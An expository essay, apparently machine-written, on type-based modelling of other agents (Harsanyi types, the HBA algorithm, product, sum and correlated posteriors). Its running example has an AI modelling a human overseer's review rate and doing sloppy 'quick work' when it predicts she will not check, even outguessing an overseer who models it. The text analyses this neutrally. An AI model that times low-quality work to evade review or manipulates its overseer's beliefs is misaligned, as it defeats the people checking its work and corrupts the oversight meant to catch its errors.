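# Modelling other agents with a finite set of types when they model you back, and the case of a human overseer

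## What it means to model another agent by types

Agent modelling is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with predicting other decision-makers. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes some portion of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, or a label like "aggressive". Poker programs, negotiating software, tutoring systems and autonomous cars all use such models. Much of the early work concerned chess and similar contests, so the field settled on the name "opponent modelling". Many researchers still use the name when the agents aren't adversaries, so an "opponent" may be a partner, a stranger in traffic or a supervisor. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) applies the term to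 agents that collaborate or negotiate.

One way to model another agent is to list types, each a complete hypothesis about how that agent behaves. In this method, called type-based reasoning, the modeller gives each type a probability and updates the probabilities as it watches the agent. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents the method as a way to reduce an infinite space of possible behaviours to a relatively small set of points in that space. The paper's intended uses include robotic elderly care and automated trading, where an agent meets strangers and learning how each one behaves from scratch is very hard.

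To define the terms, suppose that in each round an AI system submits a piece of work, such as a change to a company's software. The AI can work carefully or quickly. A human overseer, who is responsible for checking the system, either accepts the work or reviews it. Here the AI is the modeller and the overseer is the agent it models, although she has good reason to think about what the AI will do as well.

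### Histories, payoffs and best responses

A *state* describes the environment at one moment, which here means the condition of the software and the current task. An *action* is what an agent does in a round. The *history* is the record of states and actions so far, $s^0, a^0, s^1, a^1, \dots, s^t$, where each $a$ lists every agent's action in that round. A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that takes a history and returns a probability for each available action. A policy can use the whole history, but a *Markov* policy uses only the current state.

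Each round gives each agent a *payoff*, a number measuring how good the outcome was for that agent. Later payoffs usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t u_t$, where $u_t$ is the payoff $t$ rounds from now. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a payoff of 2 in every round for ever is worth 20, of which the present round contributes only 2. A gain now can therefore lower the total if it reduces later payoffs, and an overseer's reactions enter the AI's calculation through their effect on those later payoffs.

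A *best response* is the policy with the highest expected payoff given a prediction of what the others will do. *Multiagent Learning II*, a set of lecture slides, explains how to find one for a single choice. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible reply by the probability the model assigns to that reply, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the largest total. That action is a best response to the model, but it may be a poor response to the person if the model is inaccurate.

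Suppose careful work is worth 2 to the AI whatever the overseer does, while quick work is worth 3 if she accepts it and 0 if she reviews it. If we ignore later rounds, quick work is the best response whenever the chance of a review is below one third.

### Two hypotheses and Bayes' rule

Now give the AI a list of two types. A lenient overseer reviews 10% of submissions and a strict one reviews 50%. Before seeing anything, the AI gives each a probability of one half. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise these numbers: multiply each type's probability by the probability with which that type predicted the observed action, then rescale so that the results sum to one. After a single review,

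$$P(\text{strict} \mid \text{review}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

The AI's best response changes with the probability of review it expects. At the start that probability is 0.3, so quick work is worth 2.1, more than careful work. After one review it rises to about 0.43, quick work is worth 1.7, and careful work is better. Quick work becomes better again only after three acceptances in a row, since after two it is worth 1.97, still less than careful work.

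This arithmetic assumes that the overseer reviews at a fixed rate. But she may have found sloppy work in the review and decided to look more often. If the list has only these two types, her more frequent reviews count as evidence that she was strict all along.

Often the modeller also cannot see everything that matters. The standard model of a single agent with this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The state is hidden, but the agent receives observations that depend on it with known probabilities. The agent keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state and captures everything in its past observations that is relevant to its next choice. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind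 the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening for a growl, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent starts with even odds and hears a growl on the left, its probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. With one move left, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if that probability is above 0.9, so one growl is not enough. A second growl on the left raises it to about 0.97.

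An unknown overseer can be modelled the same way, with her type as the hidden part of the state. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, make this reduction for agents planning among unfamiliar agents. Every candidate policy they consider depends only on the current state. They call this "a strong assumption", because it means the other agents ignore the past and learn nothing during play.

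### Other ways to model an agent

Albrecht and Stone count type-based reasoning as one of seven main approaches to modelling other agents. Policy reconstruction fits a model of the agent's choices to its observed actions, most simply by counting how often it took each one. It can learn almost any behaviour that the model's structure allows, but it may need many observations. Classification assigns the agent a label learned from earlier data. Plan recognition infers the agent's goal, but mostly assumes that the agent doesn't know it is being watched, so it is poorly suited to a human overseer, whose job is to watch the modeller. Recursive reasoning simulates what the other agent thinks the modeller is thinking, which takes a lot of computation and assumes the agent is rational. Graphical models represent an agent's beliefs and preferences as a network, and group modelling treats a team as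 a unit. Types have the advantage of speed, since a few observations can be enough if the true type or a similar one is on the list. If the list is wrong, the predictions can be wrong too, and you can't tell this from the probabilities, because they only compare the listed types. Type-based work handles changing behaviour more often than policy reconstruction does. In the survey's tables, 9 of the 18 entries for type-based work allow for it without qualification, against 3 of 29 for policy reconstruction.

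### Three senses of "type"

The word "type" comes from game theory and has since gained two further meanings. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wanted to eliminate an infinite regress of expectations. When two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's payoffs to be. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects about firm 1's payoffs, on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 expects, and so on. Harsanyi represented everything a player privately knows as a single vector, covering both the player's payoffs and the player's beliefs about the situation. Each possible value of the vector is a type. He then replaced the endless sequence of expectations with one joint probability distribution over the players' types. In the resulting game, chance first draws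 a type for every player from this distribution, which all the players know, and each player sees only his own type.

For an overseer, a type in Harsanyi's sense would cover how much effort a review takes her, how much she minds a faulty change slipping through, and what she believes about the AI. Harsanyi also assumes that types are drawn by a lottery whose probabilities everybody knows. Albrecht and colleagues report that this assumption was controversial at the time, and it is no easier to accept here. Nobody has announced how often overseers are strict or lenient, or how often AIs are honest or careless, and the two parties could easily be working from different guesses. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose probabilities can't be derived from one shared lottery, though in most of his paper he assumes that they can.

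Albrecht and colleagues drop the shared lottery and define a type as a "blackbox" programme that takes in the history and gives a probability for each action. An expert can write the programme by hand, or software can generate it from old records or from the description of the task. They do not assume that the other agents reason about types themselves or start from the same probabilities. The programme may use the history in any way, so a behaviour that learns counts as a type. "Reviews one submission in ten" is a type, and so is "reviews one in ten until she finds a fault, then reviews the next five". Albrecht and colleagues regard this definition as consistent with Harsanyi's, since his types fix a player's strategy as well as the payoffs. Their emphasis is on behaviour, however, so two overseers with quite different motives are the same black box if they would act alike after every history.

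Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a type as a belief together with a frame: the actions the agent can take, what it can observe, how it thinks the world works, what it wants, and how it weighs later rewards against earlier ones. They derive the agent's behaviour by assuming that it chooses optimally given its belief and frame. If an overseer loses 1 unit of utility by reviewing and 5 from an undetected fault, and a review always finds the fault, she should review whenever she thinks a fault is more than 20% likely. An overseer who puts the chance at 10% accepts, and one with the same frame who puts it at 30% reviews. These are two different types, and the first overseer can become the second after a week in which many faults come to light. A single black-box type could describe her both before and after that week, because the programme would include how she learns.

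A belief-based type can predict what an agent will do in new circumstances. If the overseer's loss from an undetected fault rises to 10, her threshold falls to 10% and the prediction changes accordingly, whereas a black box responds only if its writer anticipated the change. But the belief-based type assumes rationality. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give an action probability zero if it is not optimal for the type, so a tired overseer who approves something against her own interest doesn't fit any type with her beliefs and preferences. They therefore also allow cruder "subintentional" models, which have no beliefs or goals, such as one that treats every action as equally likely or a simple finite controller.

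If we assume the agent chooses optimally, a belief-based type also gives a rule that maps histories to action probabilities. From here on, "type" on its own means such a rule, whether or not it is derived from beliefs and preferences.

### Beliefs about beliefs

If the overseer's type includes a belief about the AI, Harsanyi's regress returns. How often she reviews depends on how careless she thinks the AI is. If she is shrewd, that depends on how closely she thinks the AI expects her to look, and a full description of her would include every further layer. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, gave these infinite hierarchies a formal model and showed that it closes, meaning that a Bayesian game of Harsanyi's kind can contain the whole hierarchy. Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, offered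 a more elementary construction. They call a type coherent if, roughly, its layers do not contradict one another, and they show that a coherent type determines its owner's beliefs about the other players' types. To close the model, they also need it to be common knowledge that everyone is coherent. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, later proved that a universal space containing all possible types exists even without the topological assumptions Mertens and Zamir used.

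So the complete set of types exists mathematically, but no machine can go through it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that the set of types is uncountable while the set of computable models is only countable, so many types correspond to no program at all. The black-box reading has the same problem, because action probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, which alone makes the space of behaviours uncountable. Albrecht and colleagues therefore define their probabilities over a finite or countable part of that space. A finite type set is always a selection, so someone has to choose which types to include.

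Mertens and Zamir prove that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind. But their proof shows only that such an approximation exists, not which few types an AI should write down for an overseer whose hierarchy of beliefs it has never seen. And if the overseer is learning, a list that was once close enough may not stay that way.

In the running case, the overseer decides whether to accept or review partly based on a view of the AI that she has formed from its past submissions, and the AI chose those submissions based on what it predicted she would do. A type can in principle describe her, since a type is a rule from histories to actions and such a rule can include any amount of learning. It is much less clear that a list of types short enough for the AI to use can include an overseer who is forming a view of the AI while it models her.

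## Updating beliefs over a finite set of types

Once the AI has a list of types for its overseer, it needs a rule for turning the reviews it sees into probabilities over those types, and another for using those probabilities to decide how to work. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) combines both rules in one algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). HBA is designed for agents that must work with strangers without having agreed anything in advance, which is what "ad hoc" means here. It forms beliefs over Harsanyi's types and plans with Richard Bellman's method, which values an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of the best actions that can follow it. Albrecht and colleagues later used HBA as a general description of type-based reasoning, and most proven results about such reasoning concern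 this algorithm.

### The stochastic Bayesian game

HBA is an algorithm for one player in a *stochastic Bayesian game*. This combines Harsanyi's game with the stochastic game that Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953, in which the players' actions move them from one state to another. The game consists of:

- a set of states $S$, with a starting state and some terminal states that end the game;
- the players, with a set of actions and a set of possible types for each;
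- a payoff $u_i(s, a, \theta_i)$ for each player $i$, which depends on the state, everybody's actions and the player's own type;
- a strategy $\pi_i(H, a_i, \theta_i)$ for each player, which is the probability that a player of type $\theta_i$ takes action $a_i$ after history $H$;
- a transition function $T(s, a, s')$, which is the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the players take actions $a$ in state $s$;
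- a type distribution $\Upsilon$, which gives the probability of each assignment of types to players.

At the start of a round, chance draws the types from $\Upsilon$ and each player learns only his own. The players then act at the same time, each basing his action on the history and his type. They collect their payoffs, the game moves to the next state, and the process repeats until the game reaches a terminal state.

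In the running case, the state has to include the condition of the software and the result of the latest review, so that the history includes whether the overseer found an error. The game ends when the project is finished. The two players act simultaneously, so the overseer decides whether to review a submission before she knows how carefully the AI worked on it.

The game redraws the types from the distribution $\Upsilon$ in every round, so an overseer can in principle change type during the game. Albrecht and colleagues call $\Upsilon$ *pure* if it puts all its probability on one type, and *mixed* otherwise. Under a pure distribution the overseer keeps the same type throughout, but her behaviour can still change because a type can include learning.

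The model also requires every player to see all the states and actions. Albrecht and colleagues identify this as a central difference from interactive POMDPs, where players get only noisy signals. The requirement limits how well the model applies to an AI under supervision. If the overseer can read the AI's logs without leaving a trace, some of her reviews will be missing from the history, and the AI can't update on them.

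The AI knows every element of the game except the overseer's true types and the distribution $\Upsilon$. HBA replaces the true types with a list of hypothesised types, $\Theta^*$, and replaces $\Upsilon$ with the AI's posterior.

### From the history to an action

The AI begins with the list $\Theta^*$ and a prior $P(\theta)$ for each type on it. After a history $H^t$ it computes a likelihood $L(H^t \mid \theta)$, which measures how well type $\theta$ predicted what the overseer did. The posterior is then

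$$\Pr(\theta \mid H^t) = \frac{L(H^t \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\hat\theta \in \Theta^*} L(H^t \mid \hat\theta)\,P(\hat\theta)}.$$

There is more than one way to define $L$, and the choice turns out to matter a great deal.

Next the AI works out the expected payoff of each of its actions by looking ahead. Write $a$ for the AI's action, $b$ for the overseer's, and $\hat H$ for an imagined continuation of the real history. With one overseer, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

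$$E_s^{a}(\hat H) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta^*} \Pr(\theta \mid \hat H) \sum_{b} \pi(\hat H, b, \theta)\; Q_s^{(a,b)}(\hat H),$$

$$Q_s^{(a,b)}(\hat H) = \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,(a,b),s') \Big[ u(s,(a,b)) + \gamma \max_{a'} E_{s'}^{a'}\big(\langle \hat H, (a,b), s' \rangle\big) \Big].$$

The first line averages over the types and over what each type might do. The second adds this round's payoff to the discounted value of the AI's best action in the next round, with the imagined history one round longer. That value is calculated using the first line, so the calculation continues through every possible future. The AI takes the action with the highest value, choosing at random if several tie for highest.

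Each type's strategy receives the imagined history $\hat H$, so in the plan the overseer responds to what the AI would have done by then. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA at an exhibition in 2012, where 186 visitors played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 20 rounds against HBA and another 20 against an algorithm that learns how often a person cooperates after each of its own moves. In this game each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In over 28% of the games with HBA, the two players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with the other algorithm. HBA's average payoff was no higher than the other algorithm's, but the two players' combined payoff was higher with HBA. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to HBA's ability to plan the effects of its moves on the person, which they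 describe as manipulating the players' beliefs. An AI that plans this way against an overseer would choose its work partly for its effect on her.

### What looking ahead gains and costs

In the formula above, the posterior also depends on $\hat H$, so the AI takes into account what it will have learned by each point in the plan. Suppose again that the overseer is equally likely to be lenient or strict, and that two rounds are left. Careful work is still worth 2, and quick work is worth 3 if she accepts it. If the AI learned nothing from the first round, the best it could expect in the second would be 2.1, from quick work. But the AI will see whether she reviews in the first round. With probability 0.3 she does, and the AI then prefers careful work, worth 2. With probability 0.7 she accepts, in which case the chance of a review next time falls to about 0.24 and quick work is worth 2.27. The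 average is 2.19, so the AI expects the first observation to add 0.09 to its second-round payoff.

This is why Albrecht and colleagues say that HBA needs no separate rule for exploration. The value of an action that would reveal a difference between two types already includes the gain from telling them apart and any loss from the overseer's reaction. In the example, she reveals the same amount whether the AI works quickly or carefully, so the 0.09 doesn't affect the choice between them.

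Earlier versions of HBA left this gain out. The original paper and *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) both keep the posterior fixed at the real history $H^t$ during the look-ahead. An AI using that version still foresees how each type would react, but it values the second round at 2.1 because it plans as though its beliefs would never change. Even in the later version, the advantage depends on the true type being on the list and the AI looking far enough ahead. If either condition fails, Albrecht and colleagues accept that deliberate exploration may still be worthwhile.

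Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. If each player has two actions and each pair of actions leads to one next state, every extra round multiplies the number of futures by four. Ten rounds give about a million futures, and twenty give about a trillion. More players, actions or possible next states make the multiplier larger. A planner can limit the work by stopping at a fixed depth and ignoring later rounds, or by sampling some of the futures. In a simulated foraging task, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy sampled three futures of 20 steps each after every move, and ten of 30 steps in a larger version. Stopping too early is particularly dangerous when somebody is supervising the AI, because the planner counts the immediate reward for quick work but not the closer scrutiny that such work may provoke in later rounds.

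### Where the types come from

HBA takes the list of types as given. The simplest way to get one is to have an expert write the types by hand, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did for their exhibition. They gave HBA five types for the Prisoner's Dilemma. One always cooperates, another copies the opponent's last move, and two of the others keep track of how often the opponent has returned their cooperation. They acknowledge that writing types by hand can be cumbersome in complex domains.

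Software can also generate types from the description of the game. Albrecht and colleagues used three methods to do this for two-player games with two actions each. The first produces agents that aim for a particular sequence of joint actions. A "leader" punishes an opponent who departs from the sequence, a "follower" doesn't, and a "trigger" agent never returns to the sequence after a single departure. The second method evolves decision trees that respond to the opponent's last three moves, selecting trees that earn high payoffs and differ from the rest of the pool. The third evolves small neural networks in much the same way, and these can also learn to randomise. An overseer's job is harder to describe as a payoff table, so it is less clear what the software would start from.

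The third source is past data. *ReCollab* (2025) assumes that a teammate comes from a finite set of types and summarises its recorded behaviour using features such as how often it takes each action and how long it stays in one place. A language model compares these features with written descriptions of the types and picks the one that fits. The agent then plays the best response to that type alone, whereas HBA averages over all the types. Averaging is safer when two types are almost equally likely and call for different actions.

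Many types differ only in a number. If an overseer reviews at one rate before she finds an error and at another afterwards, ten possible values for each rate would make 100 separate types. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, replace such a set with a single type and estimate its numbers during the interaction. After each observation, their method picks some of the types, revises their estimates, and then updates the probabilities of all the types. In the foraging task, revising one type at a time could be enough for good performance. The method still uses a finite list of types and assumes that the true type is on it.

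Each type also needs a prior. The usual choice is to give every type the same one, although Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior can affect payoffs long after play begins.

### The product posterior

The standard likelihood is the probability that the type gave to everything the overseer did:

$$L(H^t \mid \theta) = \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(H^\tau, b^\tau, \theta).$$

Albrecht and colleagues call the result the *product posterior*. This is Bayes' rule as the AI applied it to the lenient and strict overseers.

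They prove that an AI with this posterior will eventually predict correctly if three conditions hold. The overseer's true type must be on the list, the prior must give every listed type a positive probability, and she must keep the same type throughout. Let $P_{\text{true}}$ be the real probability that play continues in some particular way, and $P_{\text{AI}}$ the probability that the AI gives to it. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a time after which

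$$(1-\epsilon)\,P_{\text{AI}} \;\le\; P_{\text{true}} \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,P_{\text{AI}}$$

for every continuation that has a positive real probability. The proof extends a theorem of Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games, by treating the changes of state as the moves of an extra player. The theorem puts no limit on how long the AI may have to wait.

It also doesn't guarantee that the AI will learn the true type, because the AI can predict correctly without knowing it. Suppose a person cooperates as long as the AI does, but each time the AI defects there is a chance $\lambda$ that she defects for ever after. The AI's list of types contains $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with even odds between them. If the AI defects once and she retaliates, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of $\lambda = 0.5$. From then on she is certain to defect under either type, so the AI predicts her actions perfectly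 but its probability for $\lambda = 0.5$ stays at 5/6.

In that case the remaining doubt is harmless, since the two types no longer differ. The doubt is more serious if the AI has never defected, because it then predicts her cooperation correctly in every round but has learned nothing about how readily she retaliates. The theorem covers only futures that can really happen, which depend partly on the AI's own choices. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had argued that HBA must at some point know the other players' types and would therefore act optimally, as long as those types were fixed, on the list and always learned the same thing from the same history. The counterexample shows that HBA may never know the types. An AI that doesn't know the type can still be wrong about the value of an action it has never tried.

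The condition that the type stays fixed is just as important. Suppose the list contains "always A" and "always B", and chance picks one of them with equal probability in each round. For an overseer, A could be accepting and B reviewing. The first time she reviews, the likelihood of "always accepts" falls to zero, and the first time she accepts, so does the likelihood of "always reviews". Each likelihood is a product over rounds, so it stays at zero from then on. Once she has done both, which takes more than ten rounds in only one game in 512, the formula divides zero by zero and the AI has no posterior, even though both true types are on its list.

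Replacing zero probabilities with small ones doesn't fix the product here. Albrecht and Stone recommend doing so for a related reason, since a poor early estimate of a type's parameters could otherwise eliminate the right type for good. Suppose the real chance of a review is always one half, and each type gives the "wrong" action a probability of 0.01. Six reviews and four acceptances then produce odds of 9,801 to 1 that she always reviews. Two more acceptances bring the odds back to even, and another two make it 9,801 to 1 that she always accepts.

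### The sum posterior

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore proposed adding the predictions up instead of multiplying them:

$$L(H^t \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(H^\tau, b^\tau, \theta).$$

One bad prediction now adds nothing to a type's total, but it doesn't erase what is already there. With the types "always accepts" and "always reviews", each total is the number of times she took that action, so the posterior for each type correctly approaches one half.

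But the sum can fail to identify the true type when the product succeeds. Suppose the overseer always accepts, and the list contains this type and a second one that accepts or reviews with equal probability. Each round adds 1 to the true type's total and 0.5 to the other's, so the posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3 instead of approaching 1 and 0. An AI using the sum would therefore keep expecting a review one time in six. With the product, the odds in favour of the true type double each round and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten.

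Albrecht and colleagues show that the sum posterior does learn the true distribution, pure or mixed, if two quantities go to zero. The *average overlap* measures how far the types predict the same actions:

$$\text{AO}(H^t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \big[\,\text{at least two types allow } b^\tau\,\big] \; \frac{1}{|\Theta^*|}\sum_{\theta \in \Theta^*} \pi(H^\tau, b^\tau, \theta).$$

The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a type "allows" an action if it gives the action a positive probability. The *average stochasticity* measures how random the types are, with $|B|$ as the number of actions available to the overseer:

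$$\text{AS}(H^t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \frac{1}{|\Theta^*|}\sum_{\theta \in \Theta^*} \frac{1 - \max_b \pi(H^\tau, b, \theta)}{1 - 1/|B|}.$$

Overlap and stochasticity both range from 0 to 1. If both go to 0, then in nearly every round exactly one type gives her action a positive probability, and that probability is 1. Each type's total is then the number of rounds in which it was her type, and its share of the rounds approaches its true probability. In the failed example, the overlap is 0.75 and the stochasticity is 0.5.

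Albrecht and colleagues defend these conditions on practical grounds. Learning algorithms usually randomise less as they learn, so their stochasticity can fall to zero. High overlap means that the types are nearly the same, and designers should avoid such lists anyway because they waste computation. These arguments are reasonable for the software agents they have in mind but less so for a human overseer. Spot checks work because they are unpredictable, so an overseer has a reason to keep randomising. Most overseers also accept most of the time, so their types will agree in most rounds even if they differ sharply in the few that matter.

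For types that change, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also give more weight to recent rounds. They multiply the prediction made $\xi$ rounds ago by $f(\xi) = \max[0,\, a - b(\xi-1)^c]$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. They tested this in a foraging simulation where the other agent switched between four behaviours every 10 to 20 steps. The weighted sum did significantly better than the product posterior, and it performed as well as a version of HBA that was always told the current type.

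They also tested HBA on people. At the 2012 exhibition, 241 visitors played rock-paper-scissors against it, with weights that meant only the last six rounds counted. HBA won 53.71% of the time, against 43.98% for an algorithm that counted how often the person made each move. HBA looked only one round ahead in this game, so its advantage came from recognising patterns quickly. Based on HBA's posterior, visitors used about eight types each over the twenty rounds and kept to one type for about two and a half rounds. This is weak evidence that they were switching, because the most probable type will also keep changing if a person follows one complicated rule that isn't on the list.

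Most work with types doesn't allow for switching. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) says that methods typically assume a teammate's type stays fixed and that the list contains a good representation of it. The survey mentions the sum posterior as one exception. Another, ConvCPD, turns the likelihoods of the types over time into an image and trains a neural network to detect when the type changes. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) treats switching as a safety problem. A robot shares a workspace with a partner whose type can switch once, at an unknown time, and the robot has to notice the switch during the task.

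### Several overseers at once

With more than one overseer, HBA normally keeps a separate posterior for each and multiplies them. This assumes that their types are drawn independently, which may be false. Suppose two people share the work so that exactly one of them reviews each submission, and a coin toss decides which. Each person then looks like an even mixture of "always accepts" and "always reviews". The sum posterior converges to the correct mixture for each person, but multiplying the two gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The AI therefore expects one submission in four to go unreviewed, although every submission is reviewed.

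Albrecht and Ramamoorthy solve this with the *correlated posterior*, which scores whole combinations of types. If $\theta_{-i}$ is a combination that gives a type $\theta_j$ to every other player $j$, then

$$\Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid H^t) = \eta\, P(\theta_{-i}) \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j),$$

where $\eta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In each round the formula multiplies the predictions across people, and then it adds the results over time. A combination in which both accept scores zero in every round, as does one in which both review, so all the probability goes to the two that really occur. The correlated posterior converges to the true distribution under the same conditions on overlap and stochasticity as the sum, and it covers independent types as well as correlated ones. The disadvantage is the number of combinations. Five overseers with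 ten possible types each need 50 separate probabilities under the sum posterior and 100,000 under the correlated one.

### An overseer who reacts to errors

Now suppose there is again one overseer, who keeps the same type throughout, as the theorem for the product posterior requires. Type F reviews each submission with probability 0.2 whatever happens. Type H does the same until a review finds an error, and after that reviews each submission with probability 0.8. The AI gives each type a prior of one half and uses the product posterior. It sees her accept two submissions, review the third and find an error, and then review the next two.

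| What she does | Probability under F | Probability under H | Odds, H to F | Posterior of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Accepts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Reviews, finds an error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Reviews | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Reviews | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |

The first three rounds give the AI no evidence about which type she is. Even the review that finds the error is no evidence, because it was equally likely under both types. The error makes the types differ from then on, so the next two reviews raise the odds to 16 to 1.

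The sum posterior changes much less over the same five rounds. The predictions add up to 2.2 for F and 3.4 for H, which gives H a probability of only 0.61. Once she has found an error, the true type's probability approaches only 0.68 in the long run, whichever type it is. If she is F, the AI will end up expecting her to review 39% of the time, when she actually reviews 20% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, it would then value quick work at 1.82 and always work carefully, although quick work against F is worth 2.4.

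Type H includes the effect of the AI's errors on how often the overseer reviews, because a type's strategy takes the history as an input. Replacing H with a 20% reviewer and an 80% reviewer, and letting the overseer switch between them, would describe her record fairly well but leave out why her review rate changed. In a stochastic Bayesian game the type distribution doesn't depend on the history, so her switches would not depend on what the AI had done. An AI that plans with the two fixed rates will therefore expect its errors to have no effect on how often she reviews.

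Whether the AI ever finds out which type it faces depends on its own work. Suppose quick work always contains an error, careful work never does, and a review always finds an error if there is one. At the start, quick work is worth 2.4 against either type, so the AI works quickly, and on average she first catches an error on the fifth submission. The odds between the two types are still even, but the expected chance of a review has risen to one half, so the AI changes to careful work. It can still learn about her type while working carefully, because the two types now review at different rates even if she finds no more errors. A single acceptance would make quick work the better choice again. After the two further reviews in the table, it would take three acceptances in a row.

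If a discovered error lowers the AI's payoff by 3 instead of 0, quick work is worth only 1.8 at the start, and the AI works carefully from the first day. The overseer never finds an error, so F and H make the same predictions and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long they work together. The AI predicts her reviews as well as anyone could, as the theorem guarantees. But if a harder task later makes some errors unavoidable, the AI will have no evidence about whether the first error she finds will quadruple her rate of review.

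## Adaptive agents as types

An overseer who reviews more often after finding an error is an adaptive agent, because her behaviour depends on what has already happened. A finite list of types can describe adaptive agents, although some kinds of adaptation are much harder for a modeller to handle than others.

### Four overseers

The overseer in the earlier example loses 1 by reviewing and 5 from a missed fault, so she should review whenever she thinks a fault is more than 20% likely.

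A *fixed* agent takes each action with the same probability in every round. The fixed overseer reviews with probability 0.2.

A *reactive* agent responds to recent events. The reactive overseer reviews with probability 0.8 if she has found a fault in the last three rounds, and with probability 0.2 otherwise.

A *learning* agent fits a model to the modeller's past actions and acts on it. The learning overseer estimates how often the AI's work is faulty. After $n$ reviews that found $k$ faults, her estimate is

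$$\hat q = \frac{k+1}{n+8},$$

as though she had started with a record of one fault in eight reviews. She reviews with probability 0.9 if $\hat q$ is above 20%, and with probability 0.1 if it isn't.

A *reasoning* agent predicts the modeller's actions from the modeller's aims and beliefs. The reasoning overseer knows the AI's payoffs for careful and quick work. She also knows that the AI ignores later rounds and has only the original lenient and strict types on its list. She applies Bayes' rule to her own record, as the AI would, to work out how likely it now thinks a review is. If that chance is below one third, the AI will work quickly, so she reviews. Otherwise she accepts.

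The table gives each overseer's probability of reviewing the next submission at three points in the same history.

| Overseer | At the start | After a review that finds a fault | After three further acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reactive | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Learning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reactive overseer calms down with time, but the learning overseer calms down only after a clean review, because she learns nothing about a submission's quality by accepting it unreviewed. Her memory also has no limit. After thirty clean reviews, she would have to find nine faults in a row before her estimate rose above 20% again. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a learning agent is in effect a policy with unbounded memory.

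The reasoning overseer reviews in exactly the rounds when the AI works quickly, so the AI earns nothing from its quick work. An AI with only the lenient and strict types on its list would attribute the timing of these reviews to bad luck.

Each of the four rules takes a history and returns a probability, so each is a single type and the AI can list all four. If it gives them equal probabilities and sees a review followed by three acceptances, its posterior for the reasoning overseer rises to 0.91. It can then predict her next review and work quickly in the rounds when she will accept. Her model of the AI is then wrong, because she still thinks the AI's list has only two types.

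### Changes that come from outside the history

A single type can represent an agent exactly when the observed history determines the agent's action probabilities, however complicated the agent's reasoning is. The agent may also toss private coins, because the type only has to give the right probabilities.

Suppose the overseer reviews 20% of submissions until her manager tells her to be stricter, and 80% afterwards. The AI never sees the instruction, and nothing in the AI's work prompted it. The same history can therefore be followed by either review rate, so no type can predict her correctly both before and after the instruction.

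A type can still describe her on average. If the instruction has a 1% chance of arriving before each round, a single rule based on the history gives the correct probability of a review, averaged over whether the instruction has arrived. But its forecast rises slowly after the instruction arrives. If she reviews the first three submissions, the forecast probability of a fourth review is only 0.48, and after four reviews the probability of a fifth is 0.67. A type that reacts to a discovered fault can raise its forecast to 0.8 immediately after the fault, because the fault is part of the history.

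Here the AI can reasonably model her as switching between two simple types, as Albrecht and colleagues did in their experiments with people. This leaves out the cause of a change, but the AI couldn't have seen it anyway.

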